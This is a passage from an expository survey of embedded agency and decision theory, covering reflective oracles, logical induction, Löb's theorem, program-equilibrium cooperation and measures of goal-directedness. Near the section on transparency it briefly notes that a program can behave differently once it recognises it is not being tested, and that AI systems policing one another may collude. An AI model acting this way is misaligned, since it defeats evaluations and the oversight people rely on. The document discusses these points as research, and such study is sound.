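Suppose each player asks the oracle whether the other's program shows heads more than half the time. The matcher shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. The mismatcher does the reverse.

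If the mismatcher showed heads more than half the time, the oracle would always answer yes to the matcher, and the matcher would always show heads. The oracle would then always answer yes to the mismatcher, so the mismatcher would always show tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that it shows heads less than half the time leads to a similar contradiction. The mismatcher must therefore show heads exactly half the time, so the oracle must give it each answer half the time. The oracle can do that only if the matcher also shows heads exactly half the time.

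Both players therefore choose each option with equal probability, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Neither program contains an instruction to randomise, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, but their proof gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues found a method that approximates one. At stage *k*, it takes the first *k* possible questions and looks for a set of answer probabilities, in steps of 1/2^*k*, that break none of the rules when each program runs for *k* steps. If it can't extend the answers from the previous stage, it goes back and tries others. The resulting oracle is limit-computable, meaning that the answers eventually converge, but the method gives no way to determine at any stage how close they are to the final ones.

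### Solving the grain of truth problem

Leike and colleagues let each agent consider every environment that a program can produce using random bits and a reflective oracle. These include all the computable environments that AIXI considers, as well as environments that contain other agents of the same kind.

First, a program with the oracle can produce the agent's overall prediction, which is the weighted average of all its hypotheses. Second, such a program can act optimally on that prediction. Suppose an agent with two possible actions needs to know which is better. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

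(value of the first action − value of the second + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one-half. If the actions are worth 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first. If they are worth the same, the probability is exactly one-half, and the oracle may choose for it. The best response of each agent is therefore among the policies that the others consider possible, and each can have a grain of truth about the others.

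This is enough for agents that know which game they are playing, but agents that have to learn the game can get stuck. Suppose the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails and the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds, although it would win all of them by always showing heads. The mismatcher could also win every round by learning the pattern. But if each started out nearly certain that any departure from its routine would bring a reward of zero forever, neither will try one and find out that this is false.

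Leike and colleagues avoid this problem by using Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again, rather than planning for the average of all its hypotheses. This makes it explore enough to correct mistaken beliefs about the game. They prove that in any computable game, for any margin above zero, the probability that each agent is within that margin of its best response approaches 1. The guarantee covers only situations that come up, because the agents may never learn what would have happened in the others.

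Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) wrote an extended version of this work, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They point out that the 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, and so did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They prove that ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game also converge, and they extend the results for unknown games to agents with more than two actions.

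To do this they use a stricter oracle. For each program and input, it assigns a single probability to each possible output, and these probabilities sum to 1. It answers yes for any fraction below the relevant probability and no for any fraction above it, and it can randomise only when the two are equal. If a program might run forever, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible outputs.

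### Agents that predict their own actions

Agents with reflective oracles can model one another, but each still treats its own policy as separate from its environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) remove this separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The group, based mainly at Google, wanted a theory of learning for settings with several AI systems. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment stays much the same, which is false when it contains other learning agents.

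An agent in their theory has beliefs about universes. A universe λ gives a probability for every possible history of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent's own behaviour as well as everything else. The agent gives each universe a weight *w*(λ) and updates it twice in each step. For a history *h*, an action *a* and a percept *e*:

After acting: new *w*(λ) ∝ *w*(λ) × λ(*a* | *h*)

After observing: new *w*(λ) ∝ *w*(λ) × λ(*e* | *h*, *a*)

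AIXI updates its beliefs only on its percepts. An embedded agent also treats its own action as evidence, because universes where it was likely to take that action become more probable. If other agents in those universes resemble it, its action is evidence about them too.

The agent follows EDT at every step, so it makes the first update for each possible action before predicting what would follow. A CDT agent would leave out that update when comparing actions. Meulemans and colleagues prefer EDT because it allows forms of cooperation that CDT rules out, and because it suits today's large AI models, which estimate what is likely to come next given what came before and can't easily calculate the effects of an intervention. They leave FDT aside because it is hard to formalise in this setting.

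An agent that is part of the world it models can be described as acting as if its actions decided which universe it lives in. If every universe is deterministic, each action rules out the universes in which the agent does something else, and the agent picks the action that leaves the best ones.

### Working out that the other player is a copy

Meulemans and colleagues show how an agent could infer that it is in a twin prisoner's dilemma. Two agents play the game repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

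Each agent starts with a probability *s* that the other has exactly the same policy. Otherwise, it assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool as its own. Suppose a policy from this pool would cooperate in the current round with probability *c*. Then

Value of cooperating: 2 × [*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*] = 2*s* + 2(1 − *s*)*c*

Value of defecting: 1 + 2(1 − *s*)*c*

Cooperating is better when *s* is above one-half. Below that, the agents defect. But since they are copies, they always make the same move, and each match is evidence for the copy hypothesis because an unrelated policy would match only by chance.

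Suppose *s* starts at 20%. Suppose also that 5% of the policies in the pool would defect forever against a defector, and that in each round half of the remaining ones would cooperate for the first time.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Chance that an unrelated policy would have defected every time | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 32% |
| 2 | 28.75% | 47% |
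| 3 | 16.9% | 60% |

After three rounds the probability is above one-half, so both agents switch to cooperating and never defect again. If *s* had started at 4.8% or lower, it would never have reached one-half, because policies that always defect would also have matched every time, and the agents would have defected forever. So two identical agents can end up cooperating or defecting depending only on the prior their designer gave them.

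Meulemans and colleagues argue that the starting probability should be high. Agents often share an origin, as when several AI systems run on the same model, or they arrive at similar solutions to the same problem. A universe with two identical agents also takes about half as much space to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so the Solomonoff prior gives it a higher probability.

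The last argument shows only that a copy is more probable than any particular alternative. There are a great many alternatives, and their combined probability can equal or exceed the copy's. But the example requires only a modest starting probability for the copy, as long as few unrelated policies would keep making the same moves.

They measure how strongly an agent's beliefs connect its own policy π to its environment ν by

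*S* = log₂ [*w*(π, ν) / (*w*(π) × *w*(ν))]

If the agent thinks two policies are equally likely and is certain that the other player is a copy, *S* is log₂ [0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)], or 1 bit. If *S* is zero for every combination, the agent learns nothing about the environment from its own actions and behaves exactly like a decoupled agent. On average over the universes it considers possible, an agent with connected beliefs never predicts worse than one that has the same beliefs about each part but ignores the connections, though it can predict worse in a particular universe where the similarity is misleading.

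### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, so Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium. Agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium if two conditions hold:

1. Each agent's policy is the best one by its own beliefs, with its actions treated as evidence.
2. Each agent's beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens.

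Their main theorem is about agents that play a repeated game and see all of each other's moves. It assumes that each agent's beliefs have a grain of truth about the actual universe and give every possible history a positive probability. Then, for any margin of error, there is a time after which the agents are very likely to be in a subjective embedded equilibrium, apart from prediction errors smaller than that margin. The proof applies Blackwell and Dubins's result to each agent's predictions of itself as well as of others. If the agents believe their own policies are independent of everyone else's, the theorem gives Kalai and Lehrer's convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

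The second condition covers only what actually happens, but cooperation depends on what each agent thinks would happen if it acted differently. Once the two copies are consistently cooperating, each expects that if it defected, the other would defect too, but neither ever defects and tests that expectation. If each instead believed that the other would cooperate regardless, its predictions about actual play would be just as accurate, but defecting would be the better choice.

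Requiring an agent to give every action a positive probability ensures that it can work out a prediction for each one, but the predictions may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and knows it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to be a disaster and keeps going left, even if the right path is better.

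Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which all the agents use the same probabilities to judge what would follow from an action that none of them takes. These probabilities reflect how the agents are related, for example through shared genes or because a designer makes a system play against itself. They are an input to the theory, which doesn't derive them.

### From self-prediction to planning

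Planning over an unlimited future is impractical, but an agent that predicts its own actions may be able to look only one step ahead and assume that it will then behave as its self-model predicts. At first its plans are short-sighted. But as the self-model learns from the improved choices, it predicts better behaviour in later steps, which the agent takes into account in its next choice. Meulemans and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the agent eventually acts as well as one that plans over the whole future.

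An earlier design, Self-AIXI, used the same shortcut but kept its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. Its inventors had left open whether it could have a grain of truth about itself. Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. independently showed that reflective oracles make this possible.

Meulemans and colleagues also construct a universal version of their agent, whose hypotheses include every computable universe as well as universes that contain agents like itself. The agent can use a reflective oracle or a new kind of predictor, which they call a reflective universal inductor and prove to exist. The programs that this predictor makes predictions about can also consult it.

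An agent that predicts its own actions can still fail to learn if its own behaviour is not among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter studied one such agent, joint AIXI, which predicts both its actions and its percepts using the ordinary Solomonoff prior. It fails to learn some sequences of actions and percepts.

No real computer could run the universal agent, but Meulemans and colleagues suggest it can serve as an idealised model of AI systems that predict text containing both their own actions and their observations. The agent is embedded in only some of the ways that Demski and Garrabrant describe. It can reason about itself and its copies, but it has fixed inputs and outputs, and nothing in the theory can damage or rewrite it. Most importantly, it has unlimited computing power, so it never has to leave anything out of its model for lack of space.

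### Agents that can never finish learning

Researchers who study continual learning, in which systems never stop learning, start from the agent's limited storage capacity. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out the big world hypothesis, which is that in many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent. Such an agent can't settle on a perfect policy because it couldn't store one, so it does better to keep adapting to the part of the world it currently faces.

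Researchers often represent the constraints on an agent within its world by limiting its memory or computation. In December 2025, Alex Lewandowski and colleagues published *The World Is Bigger!*, which instead derives the limit from the agent's place in the world. They define an embedded agent as an automaton, a machine that follows fixed rules, simulated inside a universal computer. The agent is constrained whatever its capacity, because it is only part of what the computer simulates. They prove that the agent's situation is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states.

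They also propose a goal for such agents called interactivity, the ability to keep adapting one's behaviour by learning new predictions. They tested neural networks on an artificial problem built around this goal. Deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, struggled to sustain interactivity. Deep linear networks, which can represent only much simpler relationships, sustained more of it as they grew larger. The result suggests that adding capacity does not by itself keep an agent learning. Interactivity measures only whether an agent keeps adapting, so a high score does not show that the agent achieves anything else.

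## How an agent reasons about its own reasoning

An agent too small to hold a full model of the world also lacks the time to work out everything that its partial model implies. It may know exactly which program a machine is running and still not know what the machine will output. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish two reasons for this. The program's input might depend on a coin toss the agent didn't see, which no amount of thinking will reveal. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, which the agent could work out by thinking for longer. The second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty.

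### Why probability theory doesn't cover it

Probability theory has a good rule for learning about a coin but none for learning about a digit of pi. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the requirement must then be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same argument applies to its denial, so B gets a probability of 0. Of the ten claims about what the digit is, one gets a probability of 1 and nine get 0 before anyone has calculated the digit. Someone who hasn't calculated it would more sensibly give each claim 10%.

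One proposed repair is to apply the law only once the agent has proved that A implies B. But this leaves open the original question of what the agent should believe before it has the proof. The traditional argument for the laws is that a bookmaker can take money from anyone who breaks them. This standard is too strict for a limited agent, because the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the agent doesn't, so only an agent that knew every consequence of its beliefs would be safe.

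### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea that nobody should be able to take unlimited money from a good reasoner, but they limit the computing power of anyone betting against it. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices of shares, one for each sentence in a formal language. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. For example, by day *n* it may have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

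A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day *n*, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The strategy sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't. These possible gains and losses are calculated by valuing the trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems published so far.

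Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the sentence is proved, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever and has risked only what it spent before then. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose neither A nor B is provable but "A or B" is, and shares of A and B cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, because at least one of the two sentences must be true.

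A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce one, and they describe how:

1. The program lists all the efficient traders and combines them into a single trading firm, which takes on one more trader each day. It limits what each trader can lose and gives less weight to those further down the list.
2. Each day it works out what the firm would buy and sell at any given prices. It then considers a rule that raises the price of whatever the firm would buy and lowers the price of whatever the firm would sell, but never above $1 or below zero.
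3. The firm's orders must change continuously with the prices, so a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit whatever turns out to be true.
4. The program searches for prices close enough to these that the firm can gain at most 1/2^*n* dollars on day *n*. Its gains can then never add up to more than $1.

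If any trader on the list could exploit these prices, the firm could too. Since the firm can't, neither can any efficient trader.

### What a logical inductor learns

Many other properties follow, usually because a trader could profit if they failed. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could gain at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. Every price must therefore approach a fixed value. These limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and the price of every theorem approaches $1.

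A much simpler program could also get every theorem to $1, by pricing each sentence at zero until someone proved it. A logical inductor does better because it recognises patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this for the *n*th output is to complete the *n*th run, and each run takes far longer than the one before. The inductor's price on day *n* for the claim that the *n*th output is 0, 1 or 2 still approaches $1 as *n* grows, however long the runs take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

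If the inductor finds no pattern, it learns the frequencies. For digits of pi that are too far out to compute in time, its price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, provided no efficient method predicts them better. It is also well calibrated, in the sense that among the claims it prices at about 80 cents, the proportion that are true approaches 80% if that proportion converges. It may not converge if the claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the claims in a block are true or false together. A reasoner who couldn't predict the blocks would be right to give each claim 50%, but the proportion of claims that had been true so far would be far from 50% at the end of nearly every block.

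The inductor also learns what its own prices are, and it can price sentences that refer to their own price, such as "On day *n*, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents." Traders should buy this sentence if its price is below 80 cents, since it is then true, and sell it otherwise. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents would leave no stable price, so orders have to change continuously with the price. As *n* grows, the price approaches 80 cents, and no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 it will be on. Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by randomising.

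None of these results establishes how long the learning takes. No program can calculate in general how long a theorem's price will take to get close to $1, because such a program could be used to determine whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also doesn't select what to think about, so an agent with an hour to make a decision can't use it to work out which calculations are worth doing.

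The most serious gap for decision theory is in reasoning about logically impossible situations. In FDT, for example, an agent must consider what would follow if its procedure had a different output. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear how well their algorithm handles such questions. Agents that can work out their own choices also face such questions, even when the decision is trivial.

### Löb's theorem

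The difficulty is clearest for agents that act on proofs, and it comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a system of axioms such as Peano arithmetic, the standard one for whole numbers, and write □P for "P is provable in this system". Löb's theorem is that if the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, the system can prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") only for sentences P that it proves anyway. For example, if it proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1. This is surprising because □P → P seems to mean only that the system's proofs are reliable, which one might expect the system to prove for every P.

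The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself and says "If S is provable, then P." We assume that the system proves □P → P, and reason within the system:

1. Suppose S is provable. Then it is provable that if S is provable, then P, because that is what S says.
2. It is also provable that S is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that the system can describe.
3. From these two facts, P is provable. By our assumption, P is therefore true.
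4. We have shown that if S is provable, then P. But this is S itself, so we have proved S.
5. S is therefore provable, and by step 4, P follows.

### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays the agent whatever it takes. The agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "If I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*." If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise, it takes the 10.

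This looks safe, since the 10 really is worth more. But let P be the sentence "If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0." The following argument shows what happens if the agent searches for long enough:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent finds a proof of it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the 10. In logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first part is false, so "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" is true as well.
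5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can prove this, because steps 1 to 4 use only the two programs and ordinary logic.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, and its conclusions about the agent are true. The agent's mistake is to treat "if I take the 10, I get 0" as information about what the 10 is worth, when the sentence is true only because the agent won't take the 10. More time to think only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

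The example is slightly contrived, because the agent takes the 10 only if its search fails. A less contrived agent would look for any proof of what both actions lead to and then take the better one. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the 10 in this simple world, where it is easy to prove that each note is worth its face value. But if the world's program were replaced with a complicated one that always pays the same amounts, that proof would become much longer. The spurious proof would hardly change, because it doesn't depend on how the program calculates the payment, so the agent could find it first.

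### Proposed repairs

An agent that allows for hardware failure can't be certain what it will do, so it avoids dividing by zero when it conditions on an action it won't take. But if it is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem, it can still construct the spurious proof within that 95%. Its predictions about taking the 10 may also be unreasonable, like those of the agent that kept left because it expected a disaster on the right.

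A stronger repair, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent occasionally try each action. An agent that sometimes takes the 10 will find out what it is worth. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. One way to prevent this is to make the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure which action it will take.

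An agent that explores by taking rare random actions can draw the wrong conclusion when others can predict its behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may overlook it as a one-off, and the agent would conclude that stealing is worthwhile. But if it stole routinely, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it, an outcome the experiment did not reveal because the theft was rare and random.

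A designer can easily find the right answer from the outside by running one agent that takes the $5 and another that takes the $10, then comparing the results. This works because the designer has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which the agent can't do from inside. People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone certain to take the $10 may think she would take the $5 only if she had gone blind, but she still expects taking the $5 to turn out worse and takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something here that we don't yet understand.

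### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent that wants to build a better version of itself. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is considering a faster successor that would follow the same rule using the same proof system. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a smarter successor will think of things the agent can't foresee. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had noticed how hard it is to write characters more intelligent than their author. The agent would like to approve the successor in advance with a general argument:

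1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. If an action is provably safe, it is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

Suppose an agent builds a successor that uses the same proof system and takes an action only if it can prove the action safe. The agent can verify that the successor follows this rule by reading its code. To trust the successor without checking each action, the agent must also prove that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. This is □P → P, where P is "this action is safe" and □P means that P is provable. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove □P → P only if it can already prove P, so it would have to check each action after all. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. It also applies to the agent's own future self, which is a successor that uses the same proof system.

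The agent can get past the obstacle if its own system is stronger than its successor's. Adding to a system the assumption that its proofs are reliable produces a stronger system that can prove the second line for the original one. But the successor, which lacks that assumption, can approve only a successor with a still weaker system. An agent that starts with ten such layers of assumptions can approve the first of a line of ten successors, each able to prove less than the one before, and the last can't approve another like itself. Someone who builds a successor wants it to be able to prove more than its predecessor.

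In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what they called tiling agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like a tile. They found technical ways to avoid the obstacle without each generation becoming weaker, but they considered the underlying problem only partly solved and had only a crude extension to agents that reason with probabilities. An agent can also trust its successors too readily. If each agent in an endless line puts off a task whenever it can prove that its successor will get it done, the task may never get done.

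Logical inductors avoid part of this difficulty because they don't require proof. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, roughly speaking, an inductor gives a sentence a probability of at least 95% conditional on later giving it more than 95%, even if its current unconditional probability is low. Paradoxical sentences are an exception. If the sentence is "the probability I later give this sentence will be below 50%", the inductor doesn't trust a later probability of exactly 50%, because the sentence would then be false. However, this result only concerns an inductor's trust in its own later beliefs. An agent that builds a successor of a different design also has to know what the successor will try to do with its beliefs.

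### Cooperation by proof

The same theorem that leads an agent to take the $5 can help two programs cooperate. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's source code first. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

One simple program cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither could do better by switching to another program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect.

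*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a better program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof about the other. Levine explains why. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so P is true. The proof system can verify this from the two programs, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and both cooperate. This works even if the two programs are written differently. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

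Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot cooperates and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. The original FairBot also searches through proofs of any length, so against some opponents it would never stop. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only proofs of up to *k* symbols, and showed that two FairBots with this limit still cooperate if *k* is large enough.

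The bounded version of FairBot is also called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than DupocBot. If "both defect" is provable, each finds the proof and defects, so by Löb's theorem mutual defection is provable.

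*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) solved, for a particular proof system, the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. The argument relies on the system treating the labels "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically, so that swapping them turns any proof into another proof of the same length. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the labels also swaps the two programs, which turns this proof into a proof that DupocBot defects, and that is what CupodBot searches for. Either both programs therefore find their proofs or neither does. If both did, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot would cooperate, which is impossible if the system proves only truths. So neither finds a proof, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

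With a large enough *k*, the program in each row gets the following payoffs:

| | Against DupocBot | Against CupodBot | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| CupodBot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

DupocBot never does worse than CupodBot here, and they differ only in the kind of proof they look for. In the five-and-ten problem, too, the agent took the 5 because finding a proof triggered that action. A designer of agents that act on proofs therefore has to consider which proofs could make their own conclusions true.

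Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The checking matters because arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong by hand, and their work refuted one that had been published. But "large enough" is still vague. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof of "if P is provable, then P is true", and, for a specific proof system, what value of *k* guarantees that two bounded FairBots cooperate. Without such a figure, nobody knows whether the search is practical for a real program.

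Programs can also cooperate without proofs by simulating each other. To prevent an endless chain of simulations, each program sometimes acts without simulating the other. If each does this 5% of the time, the chain ends after about 20 levels on average. Supporters consider this approach more robust than relying on Löb's theorem.

Both methods assume that each program can read the other's full code, but real AI systems rarely can. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study programs that receive only a probability distribution over what the opponent might be. A cautious version of DupocBot cooperates if the programs it can prove cooperative have a combined probability above some threshold. Unlike the original, it can lose to a defector that resembles a cooperator. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the only stable outcomes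 are those of the ordinary game, so both players defect. Testing a program on a fixed set of inputs has this weakness, because the program can act differently whenever it recognises that an input is not a test.

In their experiments, greater transparency made higher levels of cooperation stable. It also increased cooperation in simulated populations where successful programs became more common. Whether more cooperation is good depends on the game. For example, a designer who relies on AI systems to police one another would want to limit what each can learn about the others, so that they are less likely to cooperate.

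A real program would usually have to act before it could prove whether its opponent will cooperate. Levine suggests that a logical inductor could estimate the probability of cooperation and revise it as the search for a proof continued. The program would still need a rule for choosing an action based on that probability. If the opponent's choice depended on the program's, the program would again have to work out what would follow from an action it might already have concluded it won't take.

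## What makes a system goal-directed, and how it is measured

The programs in the last section came with their rules written out, so it was clear what they were trying to do. An observer of an animal or a trained neural network has no such rules to read, but can try to infer from its behavior, and perhaps its internal workings, whether it is pursuing a goal and which one.

The standard model of an agent as an expected utility maximiser can't distinguish goal-directed systems from others, because every system fits it. For example, a stone in a field maximises expected utility perfectly if we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it stays where it is and 0 to every other history. For any other system, there is also some utility function that rewards it for doing exactly what it does. A useful definition of goal-directedness therefore has to exclude some systems.

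### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that agents differ from other things in how we explain them. We take what he called the physical stance when we predict a system's behavior from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act as such an agent would. In his view, it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict its behavior.

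Describing a falling stone by a goal doesn't help much. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola, which Newton's laws do explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "if the room is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room close to the set temperature". The go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a lot.

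Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely can apply Bayes's rule to what she sees:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

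Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices.

The test case is a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, its goal is one of the balloons. If it is a device, each move depends only on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 combinations of the two, so the device could be following any of about 280 trillion rules.

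Suppose the triangle, already moving right, takes ten more steps in that direction across empty floor. Each step is the single best move towards the red balloon and a wrong move for the other three. In the device calculation, each direction starts with a chance of 1/4 and every step right raises the chance of another, so the ten moves have chances of 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and so on up to 10/13, which multiply to 1/286. In the agent calculation, the red balloon has a 1/4 chance of being the goal. If it is, the ten moves have chances of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, which multiply to 1/11, so the total is 1/44. The other three goals add almost nothing. The ten steps are therefore 6.5 times as likely from an agent as from a device, and the probability that the triangle is an agent rises from 50% to 87%.

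The full calculation gave these odds for some longer paths:

| What the triangle did | Odds |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device, by more than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

The triangle took nearly twice as long as necessary to reach its balloon, but it still counts as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get it there.

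The result depends on which explanations the observer considers. On another path, the triangle headed towards one balloon, then turned towards another. The odds favour a device by about a trillion to 1 if the observer assumes that an agent would keep the same goal throughout, but they favour an agent by about 700 trillion to 1 if the observer allows for it to switch goals occasionally.

An observer could try to avoid this dependence by considering every possible program and giving shorter ones more weight, as AIXI does. But some of those programs consist of a planner and a goal, so a device can imitate any agent. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however long the observer watches, which limits how strongly the evidence can favour an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computation time as well as length. But an agent's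 planning is not penalized, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty for complicated goals. They accept that the answer is relative to the observer, and their paper is subtitled "a relative definition of agency".

### Changing what the actions do

A method that considers only what a system actually does may count a stone as an agent if the stone happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because it stops the water as well as a plumber could. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make this objection to Orseau and colleagues in *Discovering Agents*. They add that when all of a system's behaviour is a single yes-or-no choice, describing it by a goal can't be shorter than stating the choice itself.

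"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a plumber plugging a pipe would fetch a bigger plug if the pipe were wider, but a stone blocking the pipe would stay the same size.

Ramana Kumar is a co-author, and the definition suits his earlier question about what will explain the future. In the marsh example, the government would change its methods if they stopped working, while the farmers would carry on whether or not the marsh as a whole was shrinking.

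Kenton and colleagues make the definition precise with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs of causes and effects in which squares stand for decisions, diamonds for utilities and circles for everything else. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. There is cheese in the right-hand square with a probability of 90%, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The diagram has three nodes in a line:

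decision (square) → position (circle) → utility (diamond)

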